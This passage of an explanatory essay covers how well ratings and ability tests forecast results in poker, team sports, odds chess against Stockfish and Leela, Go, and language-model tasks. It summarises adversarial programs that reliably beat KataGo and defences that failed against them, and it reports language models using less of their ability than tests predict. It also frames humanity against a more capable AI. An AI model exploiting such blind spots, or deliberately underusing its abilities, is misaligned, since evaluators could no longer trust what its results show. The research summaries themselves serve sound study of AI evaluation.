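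The method also averages the result over the other hands the program might have held. Researchers who know the program's strategy can do this because opponents cannot see its cards and so would have acted the same way whatever it held, as *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains. *AIVAT* (2016) reports that the method cut the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands gave the same confidence.

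If AIVAT did the same for Pluribus, the standard error without it would have been about 7.5, and a win of 4.8 would have been weak evidence of skill. Even with AIVAT, the result was borderline. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning, and found a probability of 0.028 that luck alone would do as well. A test that also allowed for Pluribus being worse than the professionals would have given about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

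In a second experiment, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Elias's loss was statistically significant, but Ferguson's wasn't. Brown and Sandholm say Ferguson's result may reflect luck, skill or his more cautious style. They could not rank the professionals in the first experiment, because AIVAT requires knowing a player's strategy and nobody can write down a human's.

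### Rankings of language models

Language models now play poker against each other, often for too few hands to show which is best. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported a five-day event in which OpenAI's o3 finished first of nine models. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists profits of $36,691 for o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok over 3,799 hands with a $20 big blind. o3 finished only $3,050 ahead of Claude, but with the standard deviation assumed earlier, luck would typically shift the difference between two players' totals by about $17,000. The event did show that Llama 4 was worse than the leaders, since it lost its entire $100,000.

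The same assumption gives a rough standard error for other tests, before any correction for luck.

| Test | Hands per model | Standard error (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Strategic Optimization* | 100 | 100 |
| The tournament o3 won | 3,799 | 16 |
| *Interactive Benchmarks* | 5,000 | 14 |
| *Game Arena* | 180,000 | 2.4 |

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had each model play 100 hands against Slumbot, an established poker program. GPT-5 lost 0.7 big blinds a hand, while Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, won 1.5. A result over 100 hands doesn't show that the smaller model plays better. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast won 27.9 chips a hand and GPT-5 mini won 22.2, but the margins of error were 53.5 and 71.3, so their order could easily be luck.

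A few results are more informative. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran only 1,000 hands, in 50 short tournaments between seven models, but it reports how much each model's result varied between tournaments. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips in total, about three standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that it was better than the average player at that table. Grok 4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-max and Gemini 3.1 Pro all finished within about 1.2 standard errors of zero, so the test gives almost no evidence about their order.

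*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of early 2026 against a specialised poker program and scored them with AIVAT. Every model did far worse than the program, which had itself beaten Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The conclusion is much safer here because the gap is wide. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates that 5,000 hands scored with AIVAT are as precise as 150,000 ordinary ones. It also reports that running a leading model costs $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, which explains why so many tests stop early.

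*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Ten models played 900,000 hands, 20,000 for each pair. Each pair played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time to reduce the effect of luck. Even without the swap, 180,000 hands per model would be enough to separate two models whose average winnings differed by about 7 big blinds per 100 hands. Closer pairs might still be impossible to rank. The organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition sensibly marked programs with close results, such as Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot, as not separated by a statistically significant margin.

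### The same problem in team sports

Sports also differ in how much you can learn from one game about which team is better. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, compared the main North American leagues in basketball (NBA), American football (NFL), ice hockey (NHL) and baseball (MLB). They converted about ten years of betting odds into chances of winning, used those to estimate each team's strength, and simulated games between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground.

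The table's first column of results gives the median chance that the better team wins one game. The second gives the resulting chance that it wins a best-of-seven series. The last comes from *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), which estimated how often the strongest team finishes the season with the best record.

| League | Better team wins one game | Better team wins best of seven | Strongest team has best record |
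|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 83% | 45% |
| NFL | 64% | 78% | 30% |
| NHL | 57% | 65% | 32% |
| MLB | 56% | 63% | 31% |

An NBA team one standard deviation stronger than its league's average would beat an average team 66 per cent of the time, while a baseball team equally far above its own league's average would win only 55 per cent. Baseball teams may be closer in ability, or chance may matter more in baseball. We can't tell which from the betting odds, just as we can't tell from a poker player's *z* whether the edge is large or the standard deviation is small, because *z* depends only on the first divided by the second.

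Playing more games makes the winner easier to predict, but slowly. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball would need series of about 75 games to make its playoffs as predictable as the NBA's. As a simple check, a team with a 56 per cent chance of winning each game wins a 75-game series about 85 per cent of the time, close to the NBA's 83 per cent for seven games.

In the last column, the strongest baseball team has the best record less than a third of the time, even though teams play 162 games a season, because it has to finish ahead of every other team, including some that are nearly as good. Finishing ahead of one chosen rival over a season is much easier.

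### Winning on average and winning this time

The 2007 New England Patriots had the highest estimated strength of any NFL team in Lopez and colleagues' data, enough to beat an average team 87 per cent of the time. They won all sixteen regular-season games and then lost the Super Bowl, the single game that decides the championship. The estimate may still have been correct. It was enough to safely forecast that they would win most of their games, but not that they would win the Super Bowl.

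Two-player poker has a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, that cannot lose on average against any opponent if the players take turns in each seat. Libratus approximated one. Even an exact equilibrium strategy could lose on a given night, because the guarantee covers only the average over all the cards that might be dealt.

An agent that wants the highest average gain may also choose a plan that will probably lose this time. Suppose one bet wins 1 big blind nine times in ten and loses 8 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1. Another bet wins 20 big blinds one time in ten and loses 2 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.2. A player who wants the most chips in the long run takes the second bet and usually loses it, while a player who only needs to finish tonight ahead takes the first.

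The forecaster therefore has to know which of these goals the player has. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told their models to maximise expected value because a model might otherwise play safe to protect its chips, or even play to entertain. Brown and Sandholm faced a similar problem when they offered an extra $2,000 to whichever of Elias and Ferguson did better against Pluribus. A player who knew he was behind might have started to gamble, so they didn't tell either man the other's score, and AIVAT reduced what a lucky gamble could gain.

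### Safer plans and second attempts

One could reply that a capable agent doesn't have to accept the odds. It can choose a less risky plan, or one that lets it try again if it fails. A friend driving someone to the airport can leave an hour early, a small inconvenience that removes most of the risk that traffic will make them late.

A safer plan makes a player with an edge more likely to finish ahead if it reduces the standard deviation proportionally more than the edge. Suppose a poker player has an edge of 5 and a standard deviation of 100 over 100 hands. A safer style with an edge of 4 and a standard deviation of 60 would improve the player's chance of finishing ahead, but if it cut the edge to 2, the chance would fall. In either case the chance stays between 51 and 53 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance with an edge of 5, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 3, and no style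 of play removes that much luck from the cards. Opponents also affect the standard deviation. A weaker player does best by raising it, and can bet everything on one hand. The stronger player can fold, but gives up chips each time.

Trying again can be much more powerful. An agent with a 52 per cent chance at each attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97 per cent of the time. This helps only if one success is enough and the agent survives its failures. A poker player can run out of money first. If a player keeps the same edge and stakes forever, the chance of eventually losing a bankroll of *B* big blinds is roughly

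exp(−2 × *E* × *B* / *σ*²)

With the assumed edge of 5 and standard deviation of 100, a player who starts with 1,000 big blinds goes broke 37 per cent of the time despite being the better player. At a table with half the stakes, the same money is worth 2,000 big blinds and the risk falls to 14 per cent, but the player wins half as much per hand. A player with enough money and time can choose the lower stakes, unlike a finalist who has one game to play.

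Repeated attempts may also all fail for the same reason. If a program's opponents have found a flaw in its strategy, they can exploit it again in each of the next thousand hands. Libratus's match lasted 20 days, which let it repair its weaknesses overnight but also gave its opponents time to look for new ones.

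## Chess with missing pieces: skill against resources, and what a rating leaves out

Chess has no lucky cards to help the weaker player, but the players can agree to start without some of the stronger player's pieces. This is called *odds chess*. At "queen odds", for example, the stronger player starts without a queen. Players use odds to make games between unequal opponents interesting, and the results show how much material it takes to offset a difference in skill.

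Chess teachers usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Each side normally starts with 39 points, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

A stronger player who starts without a queen is still trying to win, but would almost certainly lose if both sides played perfectly. They can win only if the opponent makes serious mistakes, so a forecaster has to estimate how often the opponent will make them and how good the stronger player is at provoking them. An ordinary Elo rating measures neither directly.

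### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played odds games against Stockfish 14 (estimated rating 3549), in which the engine started with missing pieces. Stockfish ran at its highest level on the chess site Lichess, with one second for each move. From an equal start, the Elo formula predicts that the amateur would score one point in about 1.3 million games.

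| Stockfish started without | Games | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins |
| Rook | About 50 | 1 win, 1 draw |
| Knight | A few | No wins |

At queen odds, the amateur avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Once both sides have lost all their knights and bishops, a material lead of 39 to 30 becomes 27 to 18, a proportionally larger lead. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

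Rook odds were far harder for the amateur. A rook starts in the corner and does little until the board opens up, so its absence hardly weakened Stockfish in the opening. By the time the extra rook became useful, the amateur had usually lost most of the lead. The teachers' values make two bishops worth only one point more than a rook, but those values suit the end of the game better than the beginning. For odds games, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* uses 7.0 for the pair of bishops and 4.6 for a rook, a gap of 2.4 points. The amateur's even score against Stockfish without its bishops is still weak evidence, since two wins in four games are compatible with a true winning rate from 7 to 93 per cent.

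The queen-odds result clearly refuted some confident expectations, including one reader's guess that the amateur would win only 1 per cent of those games. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish performed like a player rated about 720 when it started without its queen, and about 1700 when it started without a rook.

People sometimes compare humanity facing a far more capable machine to a novice facing a grandmaster. A novice with enough extra material can win, so the amateur concluded that a large advantage in resources might let people defeat an AI that was much better at planning. The amateur added that the games are very weak evidence of how large the advantage would have to be outside chess.

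Some readers replied that chess is too narrow to support any such conclusion, since a losing player can't recruit allies or invent a weapon. Others thought the games showed a limit of Stockfish rather than of skill. Its developers tune it for games that start with all the pieces, and no sensible game between strong engines reaches a position where one side has lost its queen for nothing on the first move. Its search also looks for the move that does best against the best reply, so when every move loses to the best reply, it does little to favor moves that would confuse a weak player. One player had noticed the same thing in endgames, where the computer's king often runs to the far side of the board to delay checkmate by a few moves, and its absence makes the win easy for someone who didn't know how to force it.

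The amateur's forecast was also wrong about the engine's effective goal. Unlike strong human players, Stockfish was not looking for the best chance of beating an opponent rated 1100. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once reached a rating of about 2500 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen early in every game. Those were fast games, and losing a queen during play is a slightly smaller handicap than starting without one, but his results suggested that an engine could do much better than Stockfish had.

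### Playing for mistakes

Suppose an engine is far behind and has two moves to choose from. After a quiet move, every reply leaves it with an expected score of 0.10. After a trap, the right reply leaves it with only 0.02, but a natural-looking wrong reply leaves it with 0.60. Let *v*(*r*) be the engine's expected score after the reply *r*, and *p*(*r*) the probability that this opponent plays *r*. Then there are two ways to value a move:

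value against perfect play = the lowest *v*(*r*) over all replies

value against this opponent = the sum of *p*(*r*) × *v*(*r*) over all replies

Against perfect play the quiet move is worth 0.10 and the trap 0.02, so an engine that assumes perfect replies will play the quiet move. If this opponent falls for the trap 30 per cent of the time, the trap is worth 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.19, almost twice as much as the quiet move. The trap is the better choice against anyone who falls for it more than about 14 per cent of the time, but against a more careful player it makes an already bad position worse.

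The volunteers who develop the chess engine Leela have added this kind of opponent modelling in stages. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that their odds-playing bots on Lichess relied for about a year on a setting called *contempt*, which adjusts the engine's evaluations to allow for a weaker opponent. The developers found that this helped, but that the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. Leela's neural network had learned from ordinary chess, and it often evaluated positions as if missing bishops were still on the board.

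The developers then trained networks specially for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on knight-odds games that Leela played against an engine that imitates strong human play. With this network, Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, when he had 15 minutes a game and 10 extra seconds a move. The engine Komodo Dragon had the best earlier result at these odds and this speed, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters.

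Another improvement changed the search itself. Leela searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and ordinarily it visits promising moves more often, for the opponent as well as itself. A deep search therefore models an opponent who also searches deeply. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method in which the engine stops updating its model of the opponent's choice after a fixed number of visits to a position. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to how often it had visited each one by that point. The modelled opponent keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while the engine's own moves still benefit from a deep one.

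Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching 25 times as many positions made the ordinary search worse, because a deeper search finds the replies that defeat its own traps and stops setting them. With the new method, extra computing helped at every step. If we treat the percentages as expected scores, the new method added about 160 Elo points at 800 positions, close to the 150 points that Joshi reports from games against people online.

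This is the clearest evidence that modelling the opponent matters, since both methods in each row have the same handicap, opponent and amount of computing. The size of the gain may differ against other opponents. The method is also risky. In one of Joshi's examples, the new search started from a balanced position and chose a pawn move that led to an objectively lost position, which a shallow search rated as about even. An opponent who searched further would have won.

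### What the trained engine can give away

In March 2024, Leela played the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds and lost 7 to 3. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) links that match to the contempt feature, so contempt without a specially trained network was not enough to win. After switching to odds networks, Leela beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5 to 4.5 in fast games (VnExpress, *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*).

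Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, still beat the new version in January 2025. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. Benjamin won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked and symmetrical, which left few chances for tactics. Leela won the fifth, though an international master, the title below grandmaster, had given it very slim chances of winning any game.

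The most careful test of rook odds took place at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds against players rated from 1900 to 2463. The players had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, competed for prize money and could not secretly consult an engine. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

That is a score of 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 2321. Leela made its moves at blitz speed while playing up to twelve games at once on one home graphics card. According to a Stockfish analysis of the games, everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings,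 so 2321 may be too low.

Leela also did well with an even larger handicap in fast games. In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds bots, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen and the challenger without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, in which most players had three minutes a game and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed one extra second a move. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won by 20 points to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25.

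Xiong's win doesn't show that he would beat Leela in a longer match. He finished 3 points above an even score, and luck typically shifts a 34-game total by up to 2.9 points (0.5 × √34, if there are no draws). He was also the most successful of many challengers, which makes it more likely that he had some luck. But he had a losing record on his first day and said practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him, so he may have been getting better at this kind of game.

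The developers summarise such results as a *break-even rating*, the rating a person needs to score 50 per cent against the bot. FIDE and Lichess ratings are on different scales.

| Leela starts without | Time for the human player | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute + 1 second a move | 2550 (FIDE) |
| Queen | 5 minutes, or 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2350 (FIDE) |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2400 (FIDE) |
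| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2600 (FIDE) |
| Queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 2550 (Lichess) |
| Rook | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 3050 (Lichess) |
| Knight | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 3200 (Lichess) |

The FIDE figures for queen odds come from a post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a thread on TalkChess, and those for rook and knight odds come from Leela Chess Zero. The Lichess figures are estimates from March 2025, and the bots have changed since. Kaufman (2025), in the same TalkChess thread, cites a survey of games from spring 2025. In that survey, the break-even rating at queen odds was 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black, so moving first was worth 160 points.

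### The clock, the opponents and the hardware

Leela did far better at queen odds than Stockfish had done against the amateur, but the two sets of games differed in more than the engine. The time limit, for example, matters a great deal, because Leela always moves quickly and a shorter limit mostly handicaps the human. At queen odds with one minute for the whole game and no extra time, Nakamura was the only person who had scored at least 40 per cent.

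Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz results prove nothing, because it is too easy to overlook something obvious at that speed. Kaufman replied in the same thread that a bot's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games, but he defended blitz because strong players are hard to recruit for long games and secret engine use is harder to detect in them. Whittington's objection is not decisive, because Leela has also succeeded in slower games. In Jerusalem, it started without a rook and beat most of its opponents, who had an hour and a half to think.

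Rook-odds games give a rough measure of how much the time control affects results. Giving rook odds in blitz to members of the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714, Leela performed at a 2909 level. That is 588 points above its performance in Jerusalem, and Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference to the faster time control. It also notes that the usual gap between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points, and infers that odds games widen it.

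But the opponents in Jerusalem were also much weaker, and Leela performs worse against weaker players. It reached 2417 against the titled players there, which reduces the gap to 492 points, about the usual size. Leela is set up for an opponent good enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds, so when it is well behind it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept. Stronger players play on and sometimes lose.

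Extra material is also worth less to players who can't use it. A grandmaster rated about 2400, who had played many knight-odds games with students, estimated that he would break even against a student rated about 1800. He thought a player rated 1100 could give a knight only to someone rated about 900, and that among average eight-year-olds a knight would be worth perhaps 50 points. As a child, the amateur from the Stockfish experiment often lost to a parent who played without a queen. So a knight or a queen isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. The Leela Chess Zero project once suggested about 70 Elo points for each point of material, but its later break-even ratings for slow games were 200 points apart for knight odds and rook odds, which differ by only 1 to 1.6 points of material.

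Faster hardware has helped too. Nakamura lost to Leela 14 to 2 at knight odds in blitz and then 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, and Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives a hardware upgrade as one reason it didn't. In Joshi's table, the ordinary search got worse with more computing power, so more power doesn't help by itself.

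Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) estimated that the first knight-odds bot would perform at around 2600 when opponents had five minutes plus three seconds a move. By March 2025 the estimate for the same handicap, at the same speed and on the same site, was 3200. Networks, search and hardware all changed in those sixteen months, and we can't tell from these two figures how much each contributed.

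The online records are also biased, because people choose which games to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for many handicaps and suggests that they overstate Leela's strength. People tend to keep playing at a handicap while they are losing, then stop or move on to a harder one once they start winning. Many also match Leela's speed and play worse than they would against a person. The Jerusalem results avoid much of this bias, because the organisers fixed the handicaps and everyone had a reason to play seriously.

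### How much material is enough

Leela still loses if its handicap is large enough. One person who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess played against Leela with its bishops and knights removed, and won after several losses and a stalemate. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and after some exchanges it had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger before replying. As with Stockfish, exchanges help because they remove the complications in which the better player gains an advantage.

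The 2023 experiment supports the claim that enough material can outweigh any amount of skill in chess, but it gave a poor estimate of how much is enough. The amateur, rated 1100, needed only an extra queen to beat Stockfish nine times in ten, whereas a player needs a rating of about 2350 to score 50% against Leela with the same advantage in blitz. Longer games would help the human, but they could hardly explain most of that difference, because masters with plenty of time struggled with an extra rook.

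People who knew the field well made the opposite mistake. Around 2015, the best engine and an ordinary grandmaster were about even in blitz at knight odds, and a proposal to give strong players queen odds would have sounded like a joke. The rules and the material were the same in 2025, but the forecasters had mistaken the limits of existing engines' methods for the limits of skill.

### What a rating leaves out

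Stockfish's rating predicts its results well against other engines when both sides start with equal material. But it can't predict how Stockfish would fare against an amateur if it started without its queen. Even in ordinary chess, the rating may not reflect weaknesses that seldom affect a result.

One such weakness is in judging a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break however much extra material it has. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra rooks but no way through. A person soon sees that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the game is drawn under the rules.

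The Spectator Australia describes a real game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress against Stockfish and drew after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a test in games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare in those games, so code to detect them has not been worth the extra complexity. But an opponent who knows about a weakness may be able to deliberately steer the game towards it. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against the knight-odds bot with an opening line about 250 years old.

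In the board game Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones, and a weaker player receives extra stones at the start. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is better than any professional in an even game. During training it plays some games with up to eight times as much search as its opponent, so it learns a little about exploiting weaker play. Its main developer still thinks top human players do better than KataGo when giving a much weaker opponent more than six stones, because KataGo has little information about what people find difficult.

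In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exposed a more serious weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could easily beat it. It gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones around one of the program's own groups, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help.

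KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences: this added training, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence, mostly with variations on the same ring. Joshi suggests that his search method could help because, during training, it searches for positions that the network misjudges. This is still a hypothesis, and the 2024 results are a reason to test it against attackers trained after the defence is in place.

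No single rating per player can describe these results, because they form a cycle and ratings put players in one order. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Under the Elo formula, a 97 per cent score would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. If only one in every thousand of KataGo's games were against the attacker, losing all of those would lower KataGo's average score by at most 0.001 and barely change its rating. The rating would still predict the other 999 games well, but it would be wrong almost every time KataGo met the attacker.

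## Language models building towers: capable agents that fall short of a goal they were given

A language model can have an ability and leave it unused, unlike a chess engine, which searches for the best move on every turn. Someone can give the model a goal in plain words, measure every ability the goal requires, and still get a worse result than those abilities allow. The forecast then fails even though the forecaster knew the stated goal and was right that the model could reach it. Steady pursuit of the goal is the most doubtful of the five conditions.

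In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested this condition by asking eight models to build towers from simulated blocks. They compared the towers each model built with those predicted from its own abilities.

### The block world

The blocks exist only as text. A model types a command to measure, lift or stack a block, and the program returns the result. Each block has a random height between 5 and 10 cm. A measurement gives the true height plus a random error whose standard deviation is 10 per cent of that height. The model receives instructions stating that readings are noisy, that repeating them helps and that it may take them with no limit on the number.

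Repeating the readings helps a lot. Suppose a model has to find the taller of two blocks, which are 9 cm and 8 cm high. It will choose the wrong block about 20 per cent of the time if it takes one reading of each, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it averages ten readings of each.

Everitt and colleagues set four tasks, which combine the same few abilities in different ways.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities it needs |
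|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

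Whenever a model had to build two towers, the program made the job harder. It had a 20 per cent chance of replacing each command with a random one, and a 20 per cent chance of adding an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to each reply.

The researchers also tested each ability separately. To test height estimation, for example, they asked for the height of a single block and recorded the model's error. They then simulated the full task by taking the true heights from a real run, adding an error drawn from the height test to each, and picking the two blocks that now looked tallest. They repeated this ten thousand times to predict how tall a tower the model would build if it estimated heights as accurately as it did in the separate test. In longer tasks, the simulation included the errors from every step, so the prediction allowed for small errors adding up.

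The *goal-directedness ratio* compares this prediction with what the model did:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted from abilities − random)

Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 14 cm, a model's abilities predict 18 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. The ratio is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14), or 0.5. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the separate tests had underestimated the model's abilities. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, for example by averaging 16 cm when its abilities predict only 16 cm.

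### Which models fell short

The eight models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each did 30 runs of every task and ability test with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models fell short of a ratio of 1, particularly when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They still appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, although the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Several models made full use of their abilities on Cognitive Effort, which involves no measuring.

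The usual failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to find the heights. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have. In another run, with four blocks, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest tower possible. Seeing only one of these runs would have misled a forecaster about the model.

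Ability alone was also a poor predictor of performance on the building task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when given the arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that task too, but about as many as expected from their separate tests.

Everitt and colleagues then tried to change how much effort Gemini 2.0 Flash put into Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the results stayed well below the level predicted from its abilities.

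A forecaster can partly correct for these shortfalls, because models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a 15-block tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Someone who has seen a model underuse its abilities on one task has some reason to expect less from it on another. But all these tasks involve stacking blocks, so we don't know whether the order would hold in other areas, such as programming.

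### Other explanations for the shortfall

Language models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, and a full task takes a longer conversation than a test of one ability. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the one the full task required. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the steps themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings, so conversation length may explain part of its shortfall.

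A model might also fail because it doesn't see how the steps fit together. This is unlikely in the measuring task, since in the recorded runs the models nearly always planned to measure first and stack afterwards. But in the other three tasks, all the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

The models may have been pursuing something besides a good tower, which is harder to rule out. Companies may train them to keep answers short and finish promptly, and that training could lead a model to stop after one reading. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility and compare it to the way people and animals weigh a task against saving energy. If so, the model may have been steadily pursuing a mixture of goals, and the forecaster's mistake was to treat the stated goal as its only one. The ratio can't distinguish this from wandering attention because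 it measures only progress towards the stated goal.

The researchers also left out *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer, because the ones they tried kept inventing the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which he called the *hot mess theory*. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he also suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. That fraction plays much the same role as the goal-directedness ratio. His evidence for the theory was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence.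 The second group saw less coherence in the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent. The survey is evidence of how people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence", but only weak evidence of how the entities behave.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on reasoning models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

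error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much individual answers differ from that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1.

Hägele and colleagues used several versions of this calculation, which gave similar overall patterns. The version based on squared errors is the easiest to follow. Suppose a model picks the right option 90 per cent of the time and one particular wrong option the other 10 per cent. Its average answer is 0.9 for the right option, which should be 1, and 0.1 for the wrong one, which should be 0, so the squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. Each wrong answer is off by 1 on both options, for a squared error of 2, so the average squared error is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. Subtracting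 the squared bias leaves 0.18 of variance, so error-incoherence is 0.18/0.2, or 0.9.

| Answers to one question with four options | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 10%, one wrong answer 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90%, one wrong answer 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

When the model in the last row makes a mistake, it is always the same one, but the model has the highest error-incoherence in the table. A high value can therefore mean that errors are rare rather than varied.

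### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The questions came from a graduate-level science exam (GPQA), a general-knowledge exam (MMLU) and a set about AI safety, which asked, for example, whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. The models also had to repair real software on the SWE-bench test.

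When the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the rise. So the researchers compared answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors after longer reasoning were less consistent. The software repairs showed the same pattern when the models took more actions than usual.

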